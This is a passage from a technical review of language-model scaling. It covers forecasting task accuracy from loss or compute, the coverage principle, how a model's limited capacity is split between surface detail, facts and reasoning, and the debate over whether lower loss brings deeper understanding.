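For HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, two of the three forecasts were off by about four-fifths of the true error rate. The average was still close because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

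The conditions also favoured an accurate forecast, because Gadre and colleagues chose 17 tasks on which at least one small model already beat chance by 10 percentage points. When they left out the largest model used in the fit, the gap between forecast and result for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, so the original forecast's accuracy depended heavily on including that model.

A group at Apple got better forecasts for individual tasks by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modelled accuracy Q directly from the amount of computation C used in training:

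−log Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times the computation would halve the left-hand side, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and a score of 50% would rise to 71%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero.

One study trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted curves to the runs that used less computation, and forecast the results on 12 benchmarks for the runs that used more. Forecasting accuracy directly from computation gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Forecasting loss from computation and then accuracy from loss gave an error of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used for the second step.

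This is weaker evidence against loss than it first appears, because accuracy followed loss and similar measures closely among the models Krajewski and colleagues had already trained. They attribute the worse forecasts for models they had not yet trained to using two curves instead of one, since an error in forecasting the loss grows when the second curve converts it into accuracy.

The direct method also has limits, because a smooth curve from one training recipe does not guarantee a smooth curve from another. The researchers tested it with a fixed recipe and a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and their fit excluded runs that had barely risen above chance. When they trained only on C4, a collection of general web text, scores on general questions still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. This is consistent with the irregular trends that Lourie and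 colleagues found across many experimental settings.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and 50 of them determine whether an argument is right. Fu and colleagues found roughly that share in model-written reasoning. One model lowers its loss by one bit on each of those 50 tokens. Another lowers its loss by 50 bits in total on the other 950 by learning the author's punctuation. Average loss falls by 0.05 bits per token for both models, but only the first gets better at arguing.

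If averaging hides differences like this, forecasts should improve when they use the losses on individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training a small neural network to forecast how a language model's task scores would change during training. All three people who wrote the review that found the 39% figure also worked on this paper. The network learned from 144 earlier training runs. To forecast a new run, it used the task scores from the first fifth of that run and the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 tokens of test text.

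The network's forecasts for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy for each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network also correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard method.

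A version of the network given only past task scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the token probabilities produced the other 10%, or about 0.16 percentage points. Giving the network the average probability instead was no better than giving it no probabilities, and on several tasks it was worse.

| Task | Past scores only | With average probability | With token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
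| ARC Easy | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. They support the claim that averaging discards useful information, though only a little, at least for these tasks and for someone who already has early scores. All 66 tasks involve choosing between answers. A few unreliable tokens could matter more when a model has to write a long answer, as in the 100-step calculation. It is also unclear which tokens the network uses, so the useful ones could concern either content or wording.

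### The coverage principle

Post-training changes what a base model needs to be good at, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good outputs that the model already produces. It can reinforce a right answer that has a probability of 5%, but it will almost never sample one that has a probability of one in a billion.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a measure. For a prompt x and a complete response y, let p(y|x) be the probability of the response in the data and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

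Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

with x and y drawn from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. N stands for the number of attempts the model gets. In a method called best-of-N, the model writes N responses and a check selects the best, so a good response that is somewhat too rare will still turn up, while one that is far too rare won't.

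KL divergence uses the same ratio but averages its logarithm. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that 100 questions each have one right answer, and it is the only answer in the data. Model A gives every right answer a probability of 1/4. Model B gives 90 of them a probability of 1 and the other ten a probability of 1/1024.

| | Average loss per answer | Right on the first attempt | Right within 16 attempts | Cov₁₆ |
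|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 bits | 25% | 99% | 0% |
| Model B | 1 bit | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Model B has half the loss of model A and does far better with one attempt per question. With 16 attempts and a reliable way to check the answers, model A does better. During reinforcement learning, model A would also produce some correct answers to every question, whereas model B would need about a thousand attempts to get one correct answer to each of the ten questions it does badly on.

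Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines, up to constant factors, how well best-of-N can do. The link to reinforcement learning is less certain. They cite earlier work in which best-of-N results strongly predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning, and they say that some form of coverage is probably necessary.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage, through the inequality

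Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

where KL is the divergence over the whole response in nats. The guarantee is often too weak to use, because KL divergence generally grows with the length of the response. If a model has an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10 nats. To guarantee a failure rate of no more than 10%, the inequality would then require about 7 × 10⁴³ attempts.

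Real models need far fewer, and an experiment on small models illustrates why. The models were trained on an artificial task that involved reasoning about graphs (networks of connected points). As the sequences got longer, final KL divergence grew in proportion to their length, but coverage stayed about the same. KL divergence also fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so a later version of a model could have a lower loss and solve fewer problems. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small numbers of attempts, but coverage predicted it better for large numbers.

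The theory supports next-token training more than it supports using loss to measure task performance. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and never appears in the training sample. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence is then infinite, because the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability is infinite in that one case, but its coverage failure is only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a model trained to predict the next token reaches good coverage faster than it reaches a low KL divergence. This is because the logarithm heavily penalises the model for giving observed responses very low probabilities.

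One assumption is that the training data already contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability. If the web held no correct proofs of some kind, good coverage of the web would not help a model write them. Another is that some model of the kind being trained could match the data exactly. A model with limited capacity may not be able to, although the paper shows that good coverage is sometimes still possible.

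Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the true probability of a response is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament that compares them with one another on held-out data. In the graph experiment, the winning versions did better when given many attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

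## How a model of limited size divides its capacity

A language model has to fit facts, methods of reasoning and rules about commas into the same limited capacity. How much capacity each gets depends on how much it lowers the average loss, which can differ greatly from how much it matters to a user.

### Why log loss rewards breadth

The loss on a single token has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million gives a loss of about 20 bits, and one in a billion gives about 30. Suppose legal citations make up one token in every 1,000, and a model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. The citations then add 0.03 bits to the average loss. Any other style whose tokens get very low probabilities raises the average in the same way.

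A model needs much less capacity to avoid very high loss on a style than to predict that style well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can limit its loss to 15.6 bits per token on text it can't predict by giving every token the same probability. Learning which tokens are common in citations lowers the loss further and takes little extra capacity. Beyond that, predicting citations better takes capacity the model could use to learn other things. Log loss therefore favors using some capacity for every style in the data, but the amount may be small.

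### Equal returns on the last unit

A short calculation shows how the competition works out. Suppose a model has C units of capacity and uses c₁ of them for surface detail and c₂ for content. Suppose also that the reducible loss from each falls as a power law, meaning that each doubling of capacity cuts it by the same proportion:

L = A₁ c₁^(−a₁) + A₂ c₂^(−a₂), with c₁ + c₂ = C

A is the loss that remains with one unit of capacity, and the exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls as capacity grows. One more unit for detail lowers the loss by about a₁A₁ / c₁^(a₁+1), which is the slope of the first term. If one more unit for content would lower it by more, moving a unit from detail to content reduces the total. The loss is lowest when no such move helps, so both parts must give the same return on their last unit:

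a₁A₁ / c₁^(a₁+1) = a₂A₂ / c₂^(a₂+1)

If, to use invented numbers, detail has A = 1 and a = 1, and content has A = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the condition becomes 1/c₁² = 0.1/c₂^1.5, so c₁ = √10 × c₂^0.75.

| Total capacity | Detail | Content | Content's share | Loss from detail | Loss from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 24% | 0.316 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
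| 13,162 | 3,162 | 10,000 | 76% | 0.0003 | 0.0020 |

The smallest model uses most of its capacity for detail because learning detail reduces the loss more at first. Those reductions run out faster than the ones from content, so larger models use more of their extra capacity for content. From the first row to the last, the share of capacity used for detail shrinks, but the amount grows about a thousandfold.

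The same numbers show the most that any remedy could achieve. If detail took no capacity, the loss from content would fall by 51% in the smallest model, 29% in the middle one and 13% in the largest. A remedy that works well in a small experiment could therefore help a large model much less.

These results depend on the exponents. If both are 1, content gets 31% of the capacity at every size. Swapping the two exponents reverses the trend, so that content's share falls from 39% at a capacity of about 1.6 to 17% at 120 and 6% at about 10,600. We have to measure the exponents to know which case describes real text. The calculation also assumes that detail and content share no capacity, that returns diminish smoothly and that training finds the best division.

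### The convex-loss argument

In his essay doubting that lower loss would make models much smarter, nostalgebraist argued that training spreads skill as evenly as possible because log loss is convex. The higher a token's probability already is, the less the loss falls when that probability rises by a given amount. Going from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by one bit, but going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 0.03 bits. He concluded that extra capacity goes disproportionately to whatever a model does worst. If a tiny model fails completely on some type of text, a slightly larger one will improve on that type first.

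He predicted from this that larger models should be better at everything and that abilities should arrive gradually. For example, a model that seems to understand something 10% of the time should next improve to 11%. The only exception he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic. He published the essay as an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed, and added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Its organisers had presented two tasks on which models improved smoothly and two on which they improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

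The argument is incomplete because convexity describes how loss depends on probability, while the division of capacity depends on how loss depends on capacity. At the best division, the last unit of capacity given to each kind of prediction reduces the loss by the same amount, but the model's skill can still vary widely between them. In the middle row of the table, for example, the loss from content is twice the loss from detail. Also, if a type of text makes up only one token in ten million, improving on it hardly changes the average loss, even if the model predicts it terribly.

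### Knowledge that a model ignores until it is large enough

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where small models learn almost nothing from part of their training data. They invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smallest models could recall almost none of the biographical facts. Above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly to more than 60%. This size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share of the training text.

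The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when that share was 25% or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after training on 512 billion tokens, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump was not just an effect of marking answers as right or wrong.

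Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds with the same rule of equal returns, but with a different curve for facts. Because the facts are random, knowing one doesn't help predict another, and each stored bit of fact reduces the loss by the same amount no matter how many the model already holds. By contrast, each additional bit used for web text reduces the loss by less than the one before. The best division therefore gives no capacity to the facts until the return on web text has fallen to the return on facts.

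In another invented example, the loss from web text is 1/c, where c is the capacity used for web text. Each unit of capacity used for facts lowers the loss by 0.0001, until 50 units hold all the facts. One more unit used for web text lowers the loss by about 1/c², which falls to 0.0001 at c = 100.

| Total capacity | Web text | Facts | Facts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
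| 125 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 300 | 250 | 50 | 17% |

As the model grows, the facts at first get none of the added capacity, then all of it, then none again. Their share of the total rises and later falls, so a type of content's share doesn't have to move in one direction as capacity increases.

The theory also predicts how often a fact has to appear in training text before a model of a given size learns it. If M is the model's capacity and α is the exponent for web text, the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent on M was 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often. Three families of real models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2) showed a similar pattern, with Wikipedia page views used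 as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text.

These results contradict the claim that models fix their worst weaknesses first, but they are compatible with much of what nostalgebraist saw. Some facts appear more often than others in real text, so models of different sizes cross the threshold for different facts, and average accuracy can rise smoothly as models get larger. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be harder to see in varied text such as Wikipedia, but they found similar thresholds in one simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

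Because of the threshold, removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from a full set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept 56.25% of the set, so that each remaining person appeared more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

Shorter wording had a similar effect. The researchers took real Wikipedia biographies and added bare records of each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. Records amounting to a tenth of the original biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, and raising that to three-tenths increased the number twentyfold. The longer wording had limited how many facts the model learned in this experiment, but the researchers' explanation is that long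 sentences left room for fewer mentions of each fact. That explanation doesn't require wording to have filled the model's parameters.

### Skills in order of use

An earlier theory assumes that a model learns each skill or piece of knowledge either completely or not at all. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these units quanta and suppose that predicting text depends on many separate ones. If every quantum takes the same amount of capacity and reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, a model should learn the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th most common quantum applies with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1), a model that has learned the first n has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). The loss therefore falls smoothly as models grow, even though models learn each quantum suddenly.

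Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of 500 subtasks, each of which depended on different digits of the input. As the networks got larger, they learned the subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. On most tokens, the loss of the Pythia models improved at several model sizes instead of one, which fits the theory only if several skills contribute to each prediction. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would adjust the smallest Pythia model's parameters. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics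 of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training.

A model that minimises loss should rank skills by frequency of use, times bits saved per use, divided by capacity needed. How much users value a skill does not affect its rank. Suppose a layout rule saves one bit once in every 1,000 tokens, and a method of proof saves five bits once in every million. The layout rule ranks higher even if it needs 100 times as much capacity.

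Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive a similar ranking for simple networks and then test whether training can follow it. They presented a rare task in bursts separated by gaps, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little of the task from each burst and lost it while training on common tasks. Larger networks retained enough to build on in the next burst. A small model can therefore fail to learn something it has the capacity to represent, because updates for common material overwrite the rare skill.

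Wording and layout appear in every document, so they are obvious candidates for causing this kind of overwriting. In the simple networks, a common task stops producing updates once the network has learned it. In real text, unpredictable word choices keep producing them, as Zhang and Chen's work on the scatter in the training signal implies. Huang and colleagues measured the interference directly in OLMo language models trained on ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. In a model with 20 million parameters, the updates from ordinary text often pushed along the direction that mattered for the task. With a billion parameters, the updates were almost unrelated to that direction on average. The measurement covers only one task and the part of the model that handled it, but it suggests that overwriting is mainly a problem for small models. If so, Huang and colleagues point out, showing a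 model the rare task more often may be cheaper than building a larger model.

### When the shares stay constant

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, propose that larger networks divide their capacity among tasks in the same proportions as smaller ones. They trained a small network to square two numbers at once, gave one number more weight than the other in the loss, and counted the neurons (the network's basic processing units) used for each. As the network used more neurons overall, the ratio between the two groups stayed the same. The loss on a single squaring task was inversely proportional to the number of neurons used for it.

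Both tasks are squaring, so both have an exponent of 1, and by the earlier calculation the best division must give each a constant share. Song and colleagues give essentially the same derivation. We can infer little from their result about two tasks as different as punctuation and reasoning. When they tried other functions, most eventually followed the same inverse law, but one did not, so exponents can differ even between simple mathematical tasks.

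The researchers kept the network at 1,000 neurons and changed how many it used by varying the weight of a complexity penalty relative to the task loss. With some further assumptions, their model implies that a language model's loss falls with the cube root of its parameter count, close to the 0.34 exponent reported for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence.

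### How much a parameter can store

None of these theories gives the size of a unit of capacity, but for storage, researchers can measure it by training a model on information of known size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies much like those in the experiments on thresholds, but with no web text mixed in. Each birth date has 67,200 possible values, so it carries about 16 bits. All of a person's details together carry about 47 bits, not counting the name. They compared the total information with each model's accuracy and found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. At that rate, one birth date takes up about eight parameters.

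With only 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit. The researchers also tested "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time stored about 77% as much as an ordinary model of the same total size, so using fewer parameters at each step reduces a model's storage only a little.

Later estimates range from under 1 bit to nearly 4, largely because they measure different things.

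Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and got 0.78 bits. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a method like that of Morris and colleagues to invented biographies and got estimates above 2 bits, partly because they include information specific to each person beyond the facts that a measure like Allen-Zhu and Li's counts.

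| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | about 3.6 |
| *Linger and Lose* | Information about invented people | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |

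These figures measure how much a model can store when it has little else to learn. They don't show how a model trained on ordinary text divides its storage. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding junk data to the training text sharply reduced the useful knowledge that the models stored.

Compressing a model allows a rough comparison between its knowledge of facts and its knowledge of wording. *Linger and Lose* describes models with very low numerical precision, including some whose parameters could take only three values. These models lost most of what they had learned about individuals but kept their knowledge of the sentence templates. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) similarly reports that heavily compressed small language models could still write rare words that they could no longer define.

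One explanation is that wording takes few bits. Another is that models store common wording so redundantly that it survives the damage, in which case it could take up a lot of space. Sentence templates are also far simpler than the full range of styles on the web.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's parameters, in principle, between facts, procedures such as reasoning, and language. Li argues that better training can fit procedures and language into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary fact, such as the year a student contest began, always needs the same number of bits. He tested this with 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, although small models had improved rapidly on reasoning tests.

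The result casts some doubt on the claim that wording and procedures take up much of a model. If they had previously filled a large share of it and had since become more compact, newer models should have had room for more facts, but these models showed no clear gain on the questions. Perhaps the savings were small, or the freed capacity went to skills that the questions didn't test. Li doesn't measure the size of the three parts, so his results can't show whether the claim is true.

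### Memorised facts and surface detail

Karpathy mainly objects to models using their capacity to memorise facts. In 2024 he argued that models are so large because training is still wasteful and makes them memorise the internet. He compared pretraining to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary web pages from their first few words. Models get good enough at this to recite the cryptographic hashes of common numbers, long strings of characters that hardly anyone needs to remember. He thought models have to learn both thinking and knowledge because the two are entangled in web text. He expected large models to help rewrite the training data into a better form, after which a model as small as GPT-2 could be strong by the standards of the time, though it might forget some chemistry. In 2025 he described the goal as a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices encyclopaedic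 knowledge for ability.

A language model cannot literally memorise the internet. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. It can therefore memorise only a small selection of the text and has to rely on patterns for the rest. Karpathy's complaint makes more sense if it is about the text that models do memorise and the capacity this takes from reasoning.

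It is less clear whether memorising facts weakens reasoning. In small artificial experiments, *Too Big to Think* (2025) found that no model, whatever its size, managed both factual recall and arithmetic on unseen cases when trained on the two together. But it was the larger models that memorised instead of generalising, the opposite of what a simple shortage of capacity would produce. Morris and colleagues offer a possible reason. Their models memorised individual texts until their capacity was full, and only then began to rely more on general patterns. Models trained on trillions of tokens are far past that point. Gu and colleagues note that reasoning needs some memorised knowledge, since a model can't solve a mathematical problem without the relevant definitions and theorems.

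Facts and surface detail may both crowd out reasoning, but they call for different remedies. A hash counts as a fact, because changing one character makes it wrong. A developer can leave such facts out of the training text and let the model look them up when needed, though answers are then slower and depend on the source. Lookup doesn't help much with wording, because a model has to choose words for every sentence it writes, and even with a perfect search engine it would still have to predict punctuation during pretraining. For wording, a developer can instead reduce the number of styles the model has to learn or indicate the style in advance, but even rewriting the whole web in one plain style would leave every birth date and hash in place.

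## Whether capacity moves to meaning and reasoning as models grow

As a language model grows, the share of its capacity that goes to content could rise or fall, depending on whether the gains from predicting surface detail run out before the gains from predicting content. Soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, Gwern argued that the gains from surface detail run out first, leaving a model little to improve on except meaning.

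### Gwern's ladder of losses

Gwern follows an imagined model through training and gives its approximate loss at each stage.

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, with basic punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
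| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

An untrained model needs 8 bits per byte because a byte has 256 possible values. It learns letter frequencies almost at once. Words take longer because each one appears only occasionally. The model then learns associations between words. It gives "Washington" a higher probability after "Jefferson", and once a "W" appears, it can predict the rest of the name with near certainty. At about 2 bits per byte, it has learned enough syntax to write that Jefferson was president after Washington, though it sometimes reverses the two.

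After that, each improvement affects only a few characters. Gwern's example is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability adds one bit of loss on the pronoun, or 0.014 bits per character (Gwern's figure is under 0.02), although any reader would notice the mistake. Fixing a story in which someone is alive and then dead ten sentences later reduces loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

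He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require the most intelligence. He compares this to the decisions in a person's life. Almost everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement can therefore matter a lot if it affects the decisions with serious consequences.

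Gwern also explains why training should get that far. Memorised examples and superficial patterns are the easiest to learn, but they become an inefficient use of capacity as the training text grows. For example, there are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and each sum takes about 11 bits to store. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model would need about 5.5 million parameters to memorise all the answers. For numbers up to 999,999 it would need about 10 trillion, whereas a method for adding digit by digit hardly gets any bigger. Given enough different sums, a model saves capacity by learning the method. A model can therefore get better at arithmetic while using less of its capacity for it, so better reasoning doesn't have to take a larger share of capacity.

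The ladder is less convincing as a description of the last bits of loss. Suppose an author always writes "while" and never "whilst", and a model gives the two equal probability. The model loses one bit each time, the same as it does on Janelle's pronoun. Many of the last bits come from habits like this one. In Sivan and Tsodyks's measurements, Llama's loss was already down to 0.9 bits per character, and about half of it still came from wording.

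The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because a model can match people's average loss without matching them on every text. It can save enough bits on names and stock phrases to make up for those it loses on logic. Gwern puts human loss at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 below the models he had in mind, and attributes the gap to everything those models fail to understand. He asks how anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted every text as well as a person. But GPT-2-small seemed to predict tokens better than the people whom Shlegeris and colleagues tested, and Kimi-K2-Base has reached 0.638 bits per byte (roughly one character of English) on other text.

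Gwern himself called the argument logically impeccable but wrote that it "feels too much like a magic trick". He worried that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that training might keep improving the surface modelling and adding facts without ever producing abstract thought. The second would happen if using capacity for detail and facts always lowered the loss more than using it for reasoning. He set these doubts aside because GPT-3 seemed far more capable than GPT-2.

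### Whether ability arrives fast enough

Nostalgebraist broke the case for scaling into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by using more computation and text.
2. The loss could eventually fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It could, for example, write a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
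4. Ability rises fast enough, as the loss falls, to matter in practice.

He accepts the first three and rejects the fourth. The argument matters now if a noticeably smarter model takes ten times the computation, but not if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small for researchers to distinguish from sampling error. Gwern's conclusion would then weaken his own case, because the deepest bits may also take the most computation to learn.

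The main evidence for the fourth step was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern estimated that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% reduction would bring. But his GPT-2 figure was in bits and his GPT-3 figure was in nats. GPT-3's loss in bits is about 2.5, so the fall was closer to a quarter. The two figures also come from different test texts. If GPT-3 was much more capable, ability rose more for each unit the loss fell than Gwern thought.

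Nostalgebraist questioned how much more capable GPT-3 was than smaller models. A prompt tests both whether a model can guess what the user wants and whether it can do the task, and larger models improve at both. He preferred to train a model on the task itself. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 with prompts containing a few worked examples, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had been trained on the tasks themselves. He reasoned that either the prompts failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little.

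Nostalgebraist also re-examined an OpenAI result about American presidents. In OpenAI's test, models with 100 million parameters answered as if every president were George Washington, while models with 3 billion got the order right. He instead gave models a list of presidents with their dates in office and read off the probabilities for each new name. Even when a small GPT-2 model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. Some of what looked like a jump in understanding therefore came from the form of the question. The order of a common list is also a weak test of understanding, since a model can memorize it.

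### Memorised text and deep patterns

In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus argued that models learn the same deep patterns as people by a different route, and that learning superficial patterns is a stage on the way. For example, models learn to imitate famous authors before they learn that an object still exists when it's out of sight, which children learn early. GPT-3 had little trouble keeping track of objects, though someone who had only seen GPT-2 might have concluded that language models would always fail at it.

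Nostalgebraist replied that much of the apparent progress could be compressed memorisation. A model would first learn rules that make text shorter to store, such as those of syntax, and then use them to store large amounts of text whose subject it doesn't understand. He wrote that he could not summarise Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry but could still compress the file with an ordinary computer program. A model that worked this way would seem to reason better than it could.

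He applied the idea to janus's finding that GPT-3 sorted lists much better when the prompt looked like Python documentation. GPT-3 might have no general method for sorting, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials containing short lists. Its dependence on the prompt's wording would then be a sign of memorisation. English syntax, which GPT-3 gets right almost everywhere, would be something it had really learned.

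Whether a model could have memorised texts in bulk depends on how much text it was trained on per parameter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could store about 630 billion bits, or 2.1 bits for each of the roughly 300 billion tokens it was trained on. That is close to its loss of 2.5 bits per token, so in principle GPT-3 could have stored much of its training text, but only by using nearly all its capacity. Bulk memorisation is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-3, but a poor one for the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention, which could store only 0.002 bits per token.

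Janus answered that the key question was how close compressed memorisation would get to general intelligence before its flaws began to show. Nostalgebraist expected the flaws to stay hidden for a long time, because memorising could still improve models' predictions on a large amount of text.

### The order of learning

Researchers have looked for a shift from wording and formatting to meaning by tracking what models learn first. These experiments can show the order in which one model learns things, or how models of different sizes compare. Showing that capacity moves would require measuring how much of each model's capacity goes to each.

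In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the order in which networks learn patterns by giving them data that contained only simple ones. In one experiment, they edited images so that the pixel values matched those of another class, for instance by giving a photograph of a Pekinese dog the colours typical of goldfish pictures. Between roughly the 16th and the 4,096th training step, the networks tended to assign edited images to the class whose pixel values they matched. This effect peaked at about step 512, and the networks later relied on more complex features.

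Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text, one in which each token appeared at its usual frequency regardless of its neighbours, and one in which each token depended only on the one before. The Pythia models' loss on this text fell early in training, because these simple statistics were most of what they had learned. It then rose as the models learned patterns that the nonsense lacked. Late in training it fell again, below its earlier minimum, because the models had learned to use the context to identify the kind of text. The experiment shows the order in which the models learned these things, but not how much capacity the simple statistics take up, either early or late in training.

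*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, describes two similar results from 2025. Chang and Bergen found that language models form a subnetwork early in training that predicts each token from the one before. Michaelov and colleagues found that a model's predictions very early in training correlate with overall token frequencies. *Position* also suggests that models may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns happen to be frequent, and training may favour frequent patterns. This would fit Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn skills in order of how often they are used. Both 2025 results concern timing rather than capacity, but comparing the size of Chang and Bergen's subnetwork in small and large models would show what share of capacity goes to one very simple kind of pattern.

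A model can also learn about meaning or grammar without using it much. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used 20 ambiguous tasks to separate learning a feature from using it. In one task, a model learned to sort sentences into two groups. In the first group, every sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", so the model could succeed by using either the grammar or the word order. The researchers then tested it on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Other tasks used surface features such as sentence length or whether the sentence was capitalized like a title.

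Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 RoBERTa models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on between 1 million and 1 billion words each. They compared these with the published RoBERTa-base model, trained on about 30 billion. Even models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when a task required them, but they relied heavily on the surface features when either kind worked. Only RoBERTa-base relied on grammatical features with any regularity in those cases. Replacing between 0.1% and 1% of the task's training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule could switch a model to the grammatical features, and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer replacements.

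In these results, models trained on more text used different features when more than one would work, though the models trained on less text were sometimes also smaller. The models had learned the grammatical features long before they used them over others, so this difference doesn't imply that more capacity went to grammar.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares Meta's OPT models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, and classifies tokens by whether their perplexity rose, fell or stagnated during training. Each pattern tended to appear at about the same overall perplexity whatever the model's size. Models with similar perplexity also made similar predictions. Models of every size learned the same things in the same order, so a larger model seems to get further through the same sequence.

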